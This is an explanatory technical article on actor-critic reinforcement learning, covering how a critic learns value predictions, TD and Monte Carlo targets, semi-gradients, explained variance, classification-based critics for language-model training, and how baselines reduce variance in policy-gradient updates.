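# How actor-critic training rewards a critic that never selects actions

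## What actors and critics are, and which signal trains each

Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. An actor-critic system has two learned parts: an actor that selects actions, and a critic that only predicts how much reward will follow. In modern systems, both parts are usually neural networks, or two outputs of one network, and training adjusts their parameters, the numbers that determine what a network computes.

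The actor learns by trial and error, so actions that bring reward become more likely. The critic takes no actions, so it can't learn this way. Instead, it learns to make accurate predictions from its own prediction errors. The system includes a critic because those same errors usually train the actor better than the raw reward would.

### States, returns and values

At each time step t, the learning system, or agent, is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ₊₁ and a new state sₜ₊₁. Suppose a commuter drives home every evening and wants to get there quickly. The state is the car's position and the traffic around it, the action is the choice of road at a junction, and the reward for each stretch of road is minus the number of minutes it takes.

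What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters, so the commuter would take a road with a fast first stretch even if it led into a traffic jam. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls that kind of objective tactical and one that includes long-term consequences strategic. For the commuter, γ can be 1, so the return is minus the number of minutes left to drive.

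A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. At a certain junction, for example, the commuter might take the motorway on 70% of evenings and the back road on 30%. Three quantities describe how good the situation is, and in each of them E stands for an average over all random outcomes.

The state value is the expected return from a state when the agent follows π:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

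The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage is the difference between them:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

If the motorway takes 30 minutes on average and the back road 20, the action values are −30 and −20. The state value is their weighted average, 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−20) = −27. So the motorway has an advantage of −3 and the back road an advantage of +7.

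These values depend on the policy as well as the place. If the commuter switched to the back road every evening, the value of the junction would rise from −27 to −20 without any change to the roads. The critic's task is what the field usually calls prediction, which means estimating the expected return of a fixed policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes this from control, which means finding the policy that maximises that return.

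### Training an actor without a critic

An actor can learn with no critic at all. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a class of algorithms that do this and named it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current notation its plainest form is

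θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here θ stands for the actor's parameters and α for a small positive step size (the "nonnegative factor"). The return Gₜ is the reinforcement. The algorithm "offsets" it by subtracting a reference number called a baseline, which is zero in this plain form. The last term, the eligibility, is the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. A large positive return therefore makes that action a good deal more probable, and a negative return makes it less probable.

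The case of a single decision shows most simply why this should improve the policy. If action a brings reward r(a), the expected reward is Σ π(a) r(a), summed over actions, and its gradient with respect to θ is Σ r(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇ ln π(a), the gradient is also Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a), which is the average of r(a) ∇ ln π(a) over actions drawn from the policy. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and noting the rewards, without knowing how the environment produces them. Williams proved more generally that, when rewards arrive straight after the output, the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it equals α times that gradient when all parameters have the same step size.

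One of his examples is a single artificial neuron that outputs y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise, where p depends on the neuron's weighted inputs through the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve. The update for a weight on input x is α r (y − p) x. If p is 0.2, the factor (y − p) is 0.8 when the neuron outputs 1 and −0.2 when it outputs 0. For the same input, the same reward therefore changes the weights four times as much after the rare output as after the usual one.

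Learning is harder when rewards are delayed. Williams also gave an episodic version, for runs of many steps with one reward at the end, in which a single number multiplies the summed eligibilities of every step in the run. A commuter who made nine good turns and one terrible one would adjust all ten based on the same late arrival home. The commuter would eventually favor the good turns, because they also occur in faster journeys, but this can take a great many evenings. Williams mentioned a widely used alternative for delayed rewards, pairing a learner designed for immediate rewards with a critic.

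### One pass of the actor-critic loop

Let V̂(s) be the critic's estimate of V^π(s) for state s, and let w be the critic's parameters. In the simplest actor-critic algorithm, one time step runs as follows.

1. Act. The actor computes the probabilities π(a|sₜ) and the agent draws an action from them. This evening it is the back road.
2. Observe. The environment delivers rₜ₊₁ and sₜ₊₁. The first stretch takes 5 minutes, a reward of −5, and ends at a bridge.
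3. Compute the temporal-difference (TD) error, δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). Suppose the critic's output is −27 for the junction and −16 for the bridge. Then δₜ = −5 − 16 + 27 = +6, which means the journey is going six minutes better than predicted.
4. Update the critic: w ← w + β δₜ ∇V̂(sₜ), where β is the critic's own step size. The prediction for the junction moves up from −27, some small part of the way towards −21.
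5. Update the actor: θ ← θ + α δₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ). The back road becomes more probable.

The loop then starts again from the bridge. Many systems gather a batch of steps before updating anything, but they use the same components.

Step 5 differs from REINFORCE only in using δₜ in place of the full return Gₜ, so the actor can learn five minutes into the drive instead of on arrival. δₜ includes the critic's estimate of the rest of the journey, a practice known as bootstrapping. The drawback is that this estimate may be wrong.

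The same prediction error trains both the critic and the actor. The critic's update adjusts its prediction so that the error will be smaller next time, while the actor's update makes actions followed by positive errors more common. In Barto's simple version, where both parts are weighted sums of inputs, the two learning rules have almost identical equations, but the actor's rule has its own learning rate and applies only to the weights of the action the agent chose.

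Barto also describes a case where reward comes only at the end of a sequence, as when a monkey reaches for food, picks it up and brings it to its mouth. The reward is 1 when the monkey tastes the food and 0 before that, and the critic starts out predicting 0 everywhere. Until the first success, which has to happen by accident, every error is zero and neither the actor nor the critic learns anything. The first success produces an error of 1 at the final moment, which strengthens the last action and gives the situation just before the reward a positive predicted value. On a later success, arriving in that situation produces a positive error one step earlier, which strengthens the second-to-last action although no food has come yet. The error at the final moment shrinks because the critic now predicts part of the reward. With further successes, positive errors occur progressively earlier in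 the sequence. The actor can therefore learn the whole sequence even though it learns only from the signal that immediately follows each action.

### The pole-balancer of 1983

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) made the design well known in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their system of two neuron-like elements had to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later explained in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that the task was hard because the only training information was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. The push that caused the failure might have happened many steps before the signal.

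The Associative Search Element, now called the actor, held the policy and adjusted it. The Adaptive Critic Element, now called the critic, used the failure signal to learn an evaluation that was available at every moment, so a push that made failure more likely could be penalized immediately. Learning from successive predictions is an older idea, and the earliest use known to Barto, Sutton and Watkins was in Arthur Samuel's checkers-playing program of 1959.

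### Two uses of the word "critic"

Some researchers do not call every learned value function a critic. In the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sigaud follows a standard textbook and calls a method actor-critic only if its critic learns by bootstrapping, which means using predictions in place of rewards still to come. REINFORCE with a learned baseline does not qualify, because it runs each episode to the end, trains the value function on the complete returns, and uses its output only as a number to subtract from the return. The distinction matters because a bootstrapping critic's errors can bias the actor's updates, while a baseline does not change their average.

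The narrow usage is useful when discussing bias. Here, "critic" more broadly means any learned predictor of return that helps train an actor, whether or not it bootstraps, because the question of how an evaluator comes to exist applies to both kinds.

### What it means to say that a critic is rewarded

The common claim that actor-critic training "rewards" a good critic can be about the critic's parameters, the actor's progress or engineers' choices, and these three meanings are easy to confuse.

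Training adjusts the critic's parameters using a prediction loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the returns it should predict. The critic receives no reward for high returns. If a commuter always picks the worst road and takes an hour to get home, a critic that outputs −60 predicts the return exactly, and training leaves it unchanged. If the driver gets home in 15 minutes one lucky evening, the return is far higher, but the critic's loss is worse because its prediction is off by 45 minutes. Barto and colleagues, in the paper with Watkins, make a related point that the TD algorithm is purely a prediction method when the policy is fixed, and that it can predict any observable signal. They suggest speech recognition, where the algorithm might predict a word's identity before the word has ended and its identity becomes available.

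An accurate critic improves the actor's training, and so tends to raise the system's returns. But the basic algorithm does not adjust the critic according to how much it helps the actor. Step 5 of the loop treats δₜ as a fixed number and changes only θ. If an inaccurate critic happened to train the actor faster, these updates would not move w towards it. The actor does affect the critic indirectly, since a better driver visits different roads and has shorter journeys for the critic to predict. The two are more closely linked when they share network layers, but the critic's own objective is still accuracy.

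Designers keep critics because systems with critics often get better results. They are choosing among whole designs, which explains why critics are common but not what any particular critic has learned.

### Search, and the part of it that a critic resembles

Search means generating several candidate actions or plans, using a model of the world to predict where each leads, scoring the predicted outcomes with an evaluator, and applying a selection rule that turns the scores into a choice. A commuter who searched would stop at the junction and predict where each road leads. The back road reaches the bridge in about 4 minutes, with 16 more to go, for a score of −20. The motorway reaches its slip road in 3 minutes, with 27 more to go, for a score of −30. So the commuter takes the back road, without first having to sit in traffic on the motorway.

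The loop above does nothing of the kind. It contains no model, and the critic scores only states the agent has reached, after the actor has chosen. The agent tests its alternatives by carrying them out in the world, though the older vocabulary can obscure this. The 1983 actor had "search" in its name, and Barto prefers to describe reinforcement learning as "generate-and-test" rather than trial and error.

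Actor-critic training therefore produces an evaluator, one of the three parts of search, in a system that does no search. If learned planning develops one part at a time, the evaluator could exist before the other parts. It would then matter whether scores learned only for prediction are good enough to base choices on.

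## How a critic learns from its own prediction errors

A critic learns much as any regression model does, by moving its outputs towards targets. Unusually, the algorithm has to build these targets from what happened after the agent visited a state, because the state's true value is unknown.

Many systems train the critic in batches. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, a round of critic training goes roughly like this.

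1. The actor runs under its current policy, and the system records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The critic outputs a prediction V̂(sₜ) for every recorded state.
3. The algorithm computes a target yₜ for each state from the recorded rewards and, in most versions, from those predictions.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the critic's parameters w to reduce the average of ½(V̂(sₜ) − yₜ)² over the batch.

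For a single state, the last step is w ← w + β(yₜ − V̂(sₜ))∇V̂(sₜ). If the target yₜ is rₜ₊₁ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁), the difference in parentheses is the TD error, and this is the same critic update as in the simple loop.

### Three targets for the same drive

Suppose the commuter passes a junction, a bridge and a roundabout on the way home, and the stretches that start at these places take 5, 8 and 9 minutes. Before the update, the critic's outputs for the three places are −27, −16 and −6, and γ is 1.

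The Monte Carlo target is the return that actually followed. The whole drive took 22 minutes, so the junction's target is −22.

The one-step TD target is the next reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state. For the junction, the target is −5 + (−16) = −21.

The λ-return is a weighted average of targets that use one real reward, two real rewards and so on, up to the full return. The target with n real rewards has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the full return has the remaining weight. With λ = 0.5, the junction's targets of −21, −19 and −22 have weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the λ-return is −20.75. The λ-return equals the one-step target when λ = 0 and the Monte Carlo target when λ = 1.

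The table shows one update for each target, with a step size of 0.1 and a critic that simply stores one number per place.

| Place | Old prediction | Monte Carlo: target, new prediction | One-step TD: target, new prediction | λ-return: target, new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | −27 | −22, −26.5 | −21, −26.4 | −20.75, −26.375 |
| Bridge | −16 | −17, −16.1 | −14, −15.8 | −15.5, −15.95 |
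| Roundabout | −6 | −9, −6.3 | −9, −6.3 | −9, −6.3 |

At the bridge, the Monte Carlo update lowers the prediction while the TD update raises it, because only the Monte Carlo target includes the slow last stretch. The TD target still uses the old prediction of 6 minutes from the roundabout, so the bridge's prediction will reflect the delay only on a later evening, once the roundabout's own prediction has dropped. But if one unlucky red light caused the delay, the Monte Carlo targets for every earlier place include that chance delay. Liu's *Actor-Critic Methods* explains that, in general, Monte Carlo targets are unbiased but noisy and need the whole run, while TD targets are less noisy but biased whenever the critic is wrong.

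PPO usually gets its λ-return by adding the actor's advantage estimate, which has a λ of its own, to the old prediction.

### Why the target stays fixed during an update

A target that contains V̂(sₜ₊₁) depends on w, and an ordinary gradient of the squared error would take that into account. Standard implementations treat yₜ as a constant instead and differentiate only V̂(sₜ). The result is a semi-gradient, because it leaves out part of the derivative. (A pure Monte Carlo target contains no predictions, so there the two are the same.)

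On the drive, the one-step error at the junction is +6, and the semi-gradient raises the junction's prediction by 0.6. The full gradient includes the missing part, so it would also lower the bridge's prediction by 0.6, to −16.6, which reduces the error by the same amount. But the first stretch gave no evidence that the bridge is further from home than the critic predicted. The later prediction is normally better informed, yet half of the correction would go into making it agree with the earlier one.

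With the semi-gradient, training no longer descends a single fixed loss, because every update to w also changes the next targets. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that this can make learning unstable, but proves that it converges exponentially fast for an idealized, regularized network. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) shows that one-step TD with a fixed target is stationary when the Bellman equation holds, meaning that each state's value equals its average next reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. That equation defines the policy's true values, provided that training covers all the states and the critic can represent the answer.

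According to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, use semi-gradients, although alternatives with stronger convergence guarantees exist. Semi-gradients usually work, but differentiating through the target sometimes works better. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried it on networks that predict future features of the environment instead of reward. The remaining error was 46 times smaller than with semi-gradients in a four-room maze and 22 times smaller on a robot-arm task, and the agents' final returns were higher.

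### Why the actor's objective sends the critic no gradient

The actor's objective is different. For one action, its simplest form is Âₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ), where the advantage estimate Âₜ is yₜ − V̂(sₜ). Training should raise this objective by changing only the actor's parameters θ. But Âₜ also depends on the critic's parameters w through V̂(sₜ), so differentiating the whole expression would change w too. Implementations therefore compute the advantages first and treat them as constants, so that no gradient reaches the critic. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to work in a computer terminal, updates the critic before the actor, but still computes the actor's advantages from values saved before the critic's update.

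Without this barrier, changes to the critic's parameters could raise the actor's objective without improving the driving. Suppose the commuter takes the back road, which had a probability of 0.3. The logarithm of 0.3 is about −1.2 and the advantage is +6, so the objective is about −7.2. If the critic's output for the junction rose from −27 to −10, with the target still at −21, the advantage would become −11 and the objective about +13.2. The commuter would get home no sooner, and the actor would learn to avoid the faster road.

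PPO's objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This ratio is 1 when the update begins, so the objective equals the advantage, 6. Lowering the critic's output for the junction to −40 would raise the objective to 19. At that moment both objectives give the actor the same gradient, but they would push the critic in opposite directions, and neither direction depends on how long the drive takes.

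Some algorithms send the actor's gradient through the critic without changing the critic. Soft actor-critic, mostly used for continuous actions such as steering angles, has a critic that predicts action values. In Liu's description, the actor shifts its actions in the direction that raises the critic's output, and this step updates only the actor's parameters, θ. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) treats the pair as a game in which the actor moves first and the critic responds. The actor's gradient then includes how an ideal critic's predictions would shift if the policy changed. In that game, the critic's objective is still to minimize prediction error.

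The critic is trained only to reduce its prediction error, so predicting low returns accurately matters as much as predicting high ones. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds from a given state with probability p. The expected squared error of a prediction V̂ is (V̂ − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome and doesn't depend on the prediction. The first term is zero only when V̂ = p. Predicting 0.5 therefore adds the same error whether the agent is very likely to fail (p = 0.05) or very likely to succeed (p = 0.95).

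### What the critic ends up predicting

The same calculation works for any kind of return. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the derivative of the expected squared error to zero and finds that the best prediction for a state is the average return that follows it under the policy that collected the data, which is V^π for the current policy.

This differs from the value of the best policy, which for the commuter's junction would be −20 instead of −27. A low output from the critic can mean that a situation is bad, or only that the current actor handles it badly. Other algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), estimate the best policy's value directly. DQN has no separate actor and builds its targets from the highest predicted action value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there.

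The data also limit where the critic's predictions are accurate. The loss covers only states that the actor visited, and states it visited more often count more. If the commuter never takes the coast road, the critic still predicts a return for it, but no actual return has corrected that prediction.

The correct predictions also keep changing. Each improvement in the actor changes the returns that follow from every state, so the critic has to revise predictions that were right a few rounds earlier. This would happen even with Monte Carlo targets, because the cause is the changing policy, not bootstrapping.

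For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discount, a state's value, or expected return, is the probability that the model will get the answer right when it continues from that text. A token's true advantage is the amount by which it changes that probability.

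Researchers can estimate these probabilities directly by having the model finish the same partial text many times and counting the successes. Wang and colleagues did this with 128 continuations per point. In one solution, the model wrongly stated that x = 0 was an equation's only solution, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the PPO critic's output rose by 0.036. Across responses, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at an early checkpoint and 45.91% at the last one, so guessing would have done about as well.

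Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same weakness and named it value flattening. With λ = 1, every position in a response has the same target, the final outcome R. If v̄ is the average of the critic's T outputs v₁, …, v_T for one response, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalizes any variation within the response, even where the true probability jumps. This would be harmless with unlimited data, because responses that share a beginning would end differently and their targets would average to the right value. But a long text almost never occurs twice in training. Neighboring positions also share nearly all their text, so they produce nearly the same update. When Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three well-separated positions per response, the critic's error fell by 36%,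 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

### Explained variance

The usual measure of a critic's quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

An explained variance of 0 means the critic predicts no better than a constant, and a negative value means it does worse. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that when λ is 1, G − V̂ is the advantage, so explained variance directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages.

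An explained variance of 1 would require predicting every outcome, which even a perfect critic can't do when outcomes are random. If half the states have a 20% chance of success and the other half 80%, the variance of the returns is 0.25. A critic that outputs exactly 0.2 and 0.8 leaves 0.16 of that variance unexplained, so its explained variance is only 0.36. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula as a fraction. The numerator is the variance of the true values minus the variance of the critic's errors, and the denominator is the variance of the true values plus the variance due to random outcomes. Because randomness appears only in the denominator, it moves the score toward zero but doesn't change its sign.

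Pan and colleagues also tested whether the critic's accuracy affects the actor. They added random noise to the outputs of a well-trained critic in FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The actor did steadily worse as the noise increased, and failed completely once explained variance fell far below zero. How high explained variance needs to be depends on how the actor's training uses the critic's values. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) used differences between the critic's outputs to credit separate segments of a response, and this method overtook ordinary PPO only when explained variance passed 0.60.

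The measure doesn't detect some errors. Adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged, because a constant has no variance. When a batch mixes easy and hard problems, a critic can also score well by telling the problems apart, even if it misses every turning point within a solution. Li and colleagues saw something similar as PPO training went on. The critic got better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its outputs varied less within each response.

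### Classification and cumulative log-odds

In some recent work, the critic still predicts the current policy's expected return but learns by classification instead of regression. The critic divides the range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each. Its prediction is the average of the bin centers, weighted by those probabilities. In HL-Gauss, the training target is a bell curve centered on the usual numerical target and spread over several neighboring bins. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

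*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for classification over squared error across many tasks. HL-Gauss, a classification loss, gave about 30% better results than squared error on single Atari games with mixture-of-experts networks, and 67% better peak performance in simulated robotic manipulation. Most of the systems tested learned action values without a separate actor. But HL-Gauss also did better in an actor-critic test on 63 variants of the game Asteroids, where results with squared error got much worse as the networks grew. In control experiments, binned outputs trained with squared error brought no gain, which suggests that the loss matters more than the output format. The advantage also disappeared on Atari games without randomness. This fits the explanation that classification handles noisy targets better.

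*Start Classifying* (2026) applied HL-Gauss to PPO for language models without changing the actor's update. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five sets of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy over 256 attempts rose from 15.88% to 18.74%, and the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts rose from 38.48% to 48.06%. A critic with only two bins, for success and failure, raised the share solved at least once to 45.67% but did not raise average accuracy, so the smoothed bins accounted for some of the improvement.

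The old critic's main fault was overrating attempts that were likely to fail. On one problem set, its average advantage was −0.597 for failures and +0.227 for successes, while the averages with HL-Gauss were roughly −0.46 and +0.46. The imbalance is weak evidence on its own, because even a perfect critic gives unequal advantages when successes and failures are not equally common. A comparison with success rates measured from 256 continuations provides better evidence. In that comparison, HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 19.4%. All the tests used Qwen models of 4 to 7 billion parameters.

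*Trust the Critic More* (2026) extends classification by using the language model itself as the critic. The model writes its estimate as a value from a fixed grid and learns this through ordinary next-token prediction.

TPPO, the method that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses the critic's failure to follow changes within a response. It relies on Bayes' rule. If a token is three times as likely in continuations that succeed as in those that fail, it triples the odds of success, for example from 1:1 to 3:1, which moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. So the critic outputs one number per token, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

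V̂ₜ = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities. The first number gives the predicted chance of success from the prompt alone, and each later number changes that prediction. The final outcome is still the only training signal, but each change affects every later prediction, so its gradient combines the errors from that point to the end of the response.

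Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Switching an ordinary PPO critic to cross-entropy loss helped less, and TPPO with squared error did badly, so both the running sum and the cross-entropy loss seem necessary.

The critic is still poor at what it was designed for. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed actor, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss. Accuracy on the signs of the full advantages improved far more during training, by 15 to 20 points at the later checkpoints. Better overall estimates of the chance of success may therefore explain more of the gain than skill at spotting the step where a solution goes wrong.

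## How a critic reduces the noise in the actor's updates

REINFORCE's updates point in the right direction on average, but each one is based on a single return, which depends heavily on luck. On a public holiday the drive home might take 12 minutes by the back road and 18 by the motorway, and in snow it might take 45 and 60. The back road is faster on both evenings, yet a motorway drive on the holiday has a much higher return than a back-road drive in snow. Because the conditions affect the return more than the choice of road does, the actor needs many evenings to learn that the back road is faster.

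A critic that receives the date and the weather can predict most of this variation. Subtracting its prediction from the return leaves a number that mostly reflects the choice of road. With a baseline b(s), the actor's update becomes

θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

### Why the average update stays the same

The baseline changes the average update only through the average of b(s) ∇ ln π(a|s). For any one state, summing over actions, that average is

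Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ ln π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇ ln π = ∇π and moves b(s) outside the sum, which is possible only because b(s) is the same for every action. The rest follows because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters. The proof doesn't require b(s) to be accurate. A very inaccurate critic can make the updates noisier, but it doesn't shift their average unless the algorithm also bootstraps.

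If the baseline depends on the action, it has to stay inside the sum over actions, and the resulting term, Σ b(s,a) ∇π(a|s), is generally not zero. If b(s,a) equals the action value Q^π(s,a), the return minus the baseline averages zero for every action, so the actor's average update is zero. An algorithm can still use an action-dependent baseline if it adds this term back to the update.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) points out a less obvious way to break the condition. An algorithm can fit the critic to the latest batch of returns and then use the new predictions to update the actor on the same batch. The baseline then depends on the actions in that batch, because the returns do. A powerful enough network could memorize every return, so the differences used to update the actor would all be zero. Saving the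 critic's predictions before its update, as *T1* does, avoids the problem.

### A critic with information the actor lacks

The critic may also use information z that the actor never receives, if z is independent of the current action given the state s that the actor sees. The action probabilities are then π(a|s) for every value of z, so b(s,z) factors out of the sum just as b(s) did. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) proved a similar result in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* for a policy that acts on partial observations while its baseline depends on the full hidden state.

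For example, while the commuter is learning, the critic could receive the current traffic on every road, although the commuter sees only the junction. It could also receive some facts about the future, such as a power cut that will hit the whole town at seven o'clock. But it couldn't receive the arrival time or the traffic the commuter later meets, because both depend on the road taken.

Such privileged critics are practical because a trained actor can work without its critic. A simulator can give the critic the floor's exact friction during training, and the deployed robot never has to measure it.

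### Two rooms

A small example shows how much noise a baseline can remove. An agent starts in one of two equally likely rooms and takes action A or B with equal probability. In the rich room, the reward is 12 for A and 10 for B. In the poor room, it is 2 for A and 0 for B. A single policy parameter controls the choice in both rooms. The score, which is the derivative of ln π with respect to that parameter, is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Each entry in the table is one possible gradient sample, calculated by subtracting the baseline from the reward and multiplying the result by the score.

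| Baseline | Rich, A | Rich, B | Poor, A | Poor, B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 15.25 |
| Constant 6 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| Room values, 11 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean is 0.5 in every row, as the proof requires. But with the constant baseline, taking A in the poor room makes A less probable, even though A is the better action there. The reward of 2 is below the overall average of 6 only because the room is poor. Using each room's value as the baseline corrects for this, so every sample favors A by the same amount.

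Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, a fifth of the true gradient, the actor would need 1,525 samples with no baseline and 625 with a constant baseline. With the room values as the baseline, one sample gives the exact gradient.

The variance doesn't reach zero in real tasks. If chance raised or lowered every reward by 1, the variance with the room values would be 0.25. Zero variance also requires A to have the same advantage in both rooms. If the rich room paid 13 and 9, its samples would be 1 and the poor room's would still be 0.5, for a variance of 0.0625. The two actions must also be equally probable in this example, so that their scores are equal in size.

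### The baseline with the least variance

Suppose training has raised the probability of A to 80%. If the policy is a logistic function of its parameter, like Williams's artificial neuron, the scores are now +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. With the rich room's value of 11.6 as the baseline, the samples there are 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for A and −1.6 × −0.8 = 1.28 for B, with a variance of about 0.23. A baseline of 10.4 would make both samples 0.32 and remove the variance.

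Greensmith and colleagues derived the variance-minimizing baseline in general:

b*(s) = E[‖∇ ln π(a|s)‖² G | s] / E[‖∇ ln π(a|s)‖² | s]

The baseline b* is an average of returns in which each action's weight is its probability times its squared score. The state value V^π weights actions by probability alone. Rare actions have large scores, so they pull b* toward their own returns. In the rich room, B gets 80% of the weight in b* although the agent takes it only 20% of the time.

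They also showed that any baseline b other than the optimal b* adds E[‖∇ ln π‖² (b − b*)²] to the minimum variance. When A and B are equally probable, b* equals the room value, the average squared score is 0.25, and the formula reproduces the table. A constant baseline of 6 differs from b* by 5 in each room, so it adds 0.25 × 25 = 6.25.

Subtracting a single constant from rewards is a cruder choice. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best constant approaches the long-run average reward as the bias from discounting disappears. Greensmith and colleagues showed that another popular constant, the average discounted value, is generally not the best.

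In practice, critics learn V^π rather than b*. If the size of the score is unrelated to the return, the variance is lowest when the mean squared difference between return and baseline is lowest, and this difference is the critic's ordinary training loss. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same criterion using an approximation and reports that V^π gives almost the lowest possible variance, so a critic trained only for accuracy also provides a nearly optimal baseline for the actor.

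Greensmith and colleagues also tried training the baseline by gradient descent to minimize a bound on the variance of the actor's gradient estimate, instead of prediction error. In a three-state test problem, this clearly worked better than using no baseline.

A wrong critic can be better than a correct one. Suppose an actor multiplies its scores by the critic's value for the next state, without subtracting anything. If every state gives the same reward c, no action is better than another, so the true gradient is zero. The correct value is c/(1 − γ) everywhere, and using it produces gradient samples that scatter around zero. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere makes every sample exactly zero.

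### How much noise learned critics removed

In 2018, two groups measured what baselines did in the deep reinforcement learning of the time. Tucker and colleagues wanted to know whether action-dependent baselines, with the correction term added back, were better than ordinary ones, as several papers had reported. They split the gradient's variance into three parts, due to the states the agent happens to visit, the actions it happens to choose there, and whatever happens afterwards. A baseline can reduce only the part due to the choice of actions. (In the two-room example, the other parts are zero.)

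One study first used a simulated point mass moving in a plane for 100 steps, a task simple enough to calculate the variance of the actor's updates almost exactly. Without a baseline, the choice of actions caused far more of this variance than the other sources did. Using the true state value as the baseline removed most of the variance from actions. The rest was much smaller than the noise from later events, so even a perfect baseline that also depended on the action would have helped little.

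Tucker and colleagues trained actors with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, on two simulated robots, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. With full returns, noise from later events dominated again. With generalized advantage estimation, which uses the critic to reduce that noise, a perfect action-dependent baseline could have lowered the variance further. But learned baselines that received the action gave about the same variance as those that didn't, and both gave much more than perfect baselines would have. These results suggest that making the critic more accurate could reduce variance more than giving it the action as an input.

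Researchers read the published code to explain the earlier successes. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main part of its gradient but not the correction term, which introduced a bias. The biased code beat TRPO on both robots, but a corrected version did about as well as TRPO. Another paper had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but its value function fitted poorly, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline gave a comparable reduction.

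Tucker and colleagues improved the critic itself. Episodes in these tasks end after a fixed time, so the return still to come shrinks toward the end, but standard critics had no information about the time left. The new critic had two outputs, roughly an average reward per step and an offset. It multiplied the first by the discounted time remaining and added the second. This worked better than both kinds of extra baseline across the test tasks. However, they expected action-dependent baselines to matter more where a single action, such as stepping off a cliff, can decide the outcome.

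Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, studied PPO and TRPO on simulated robots. They compared the learned critic with no baseline and with a close approximation of the true value function, fitted to 5 million state-action pairs from the current policy. In each case, they repeatedly estimated the gradient from fresh data and measured how closely the estimates agreed in direction.

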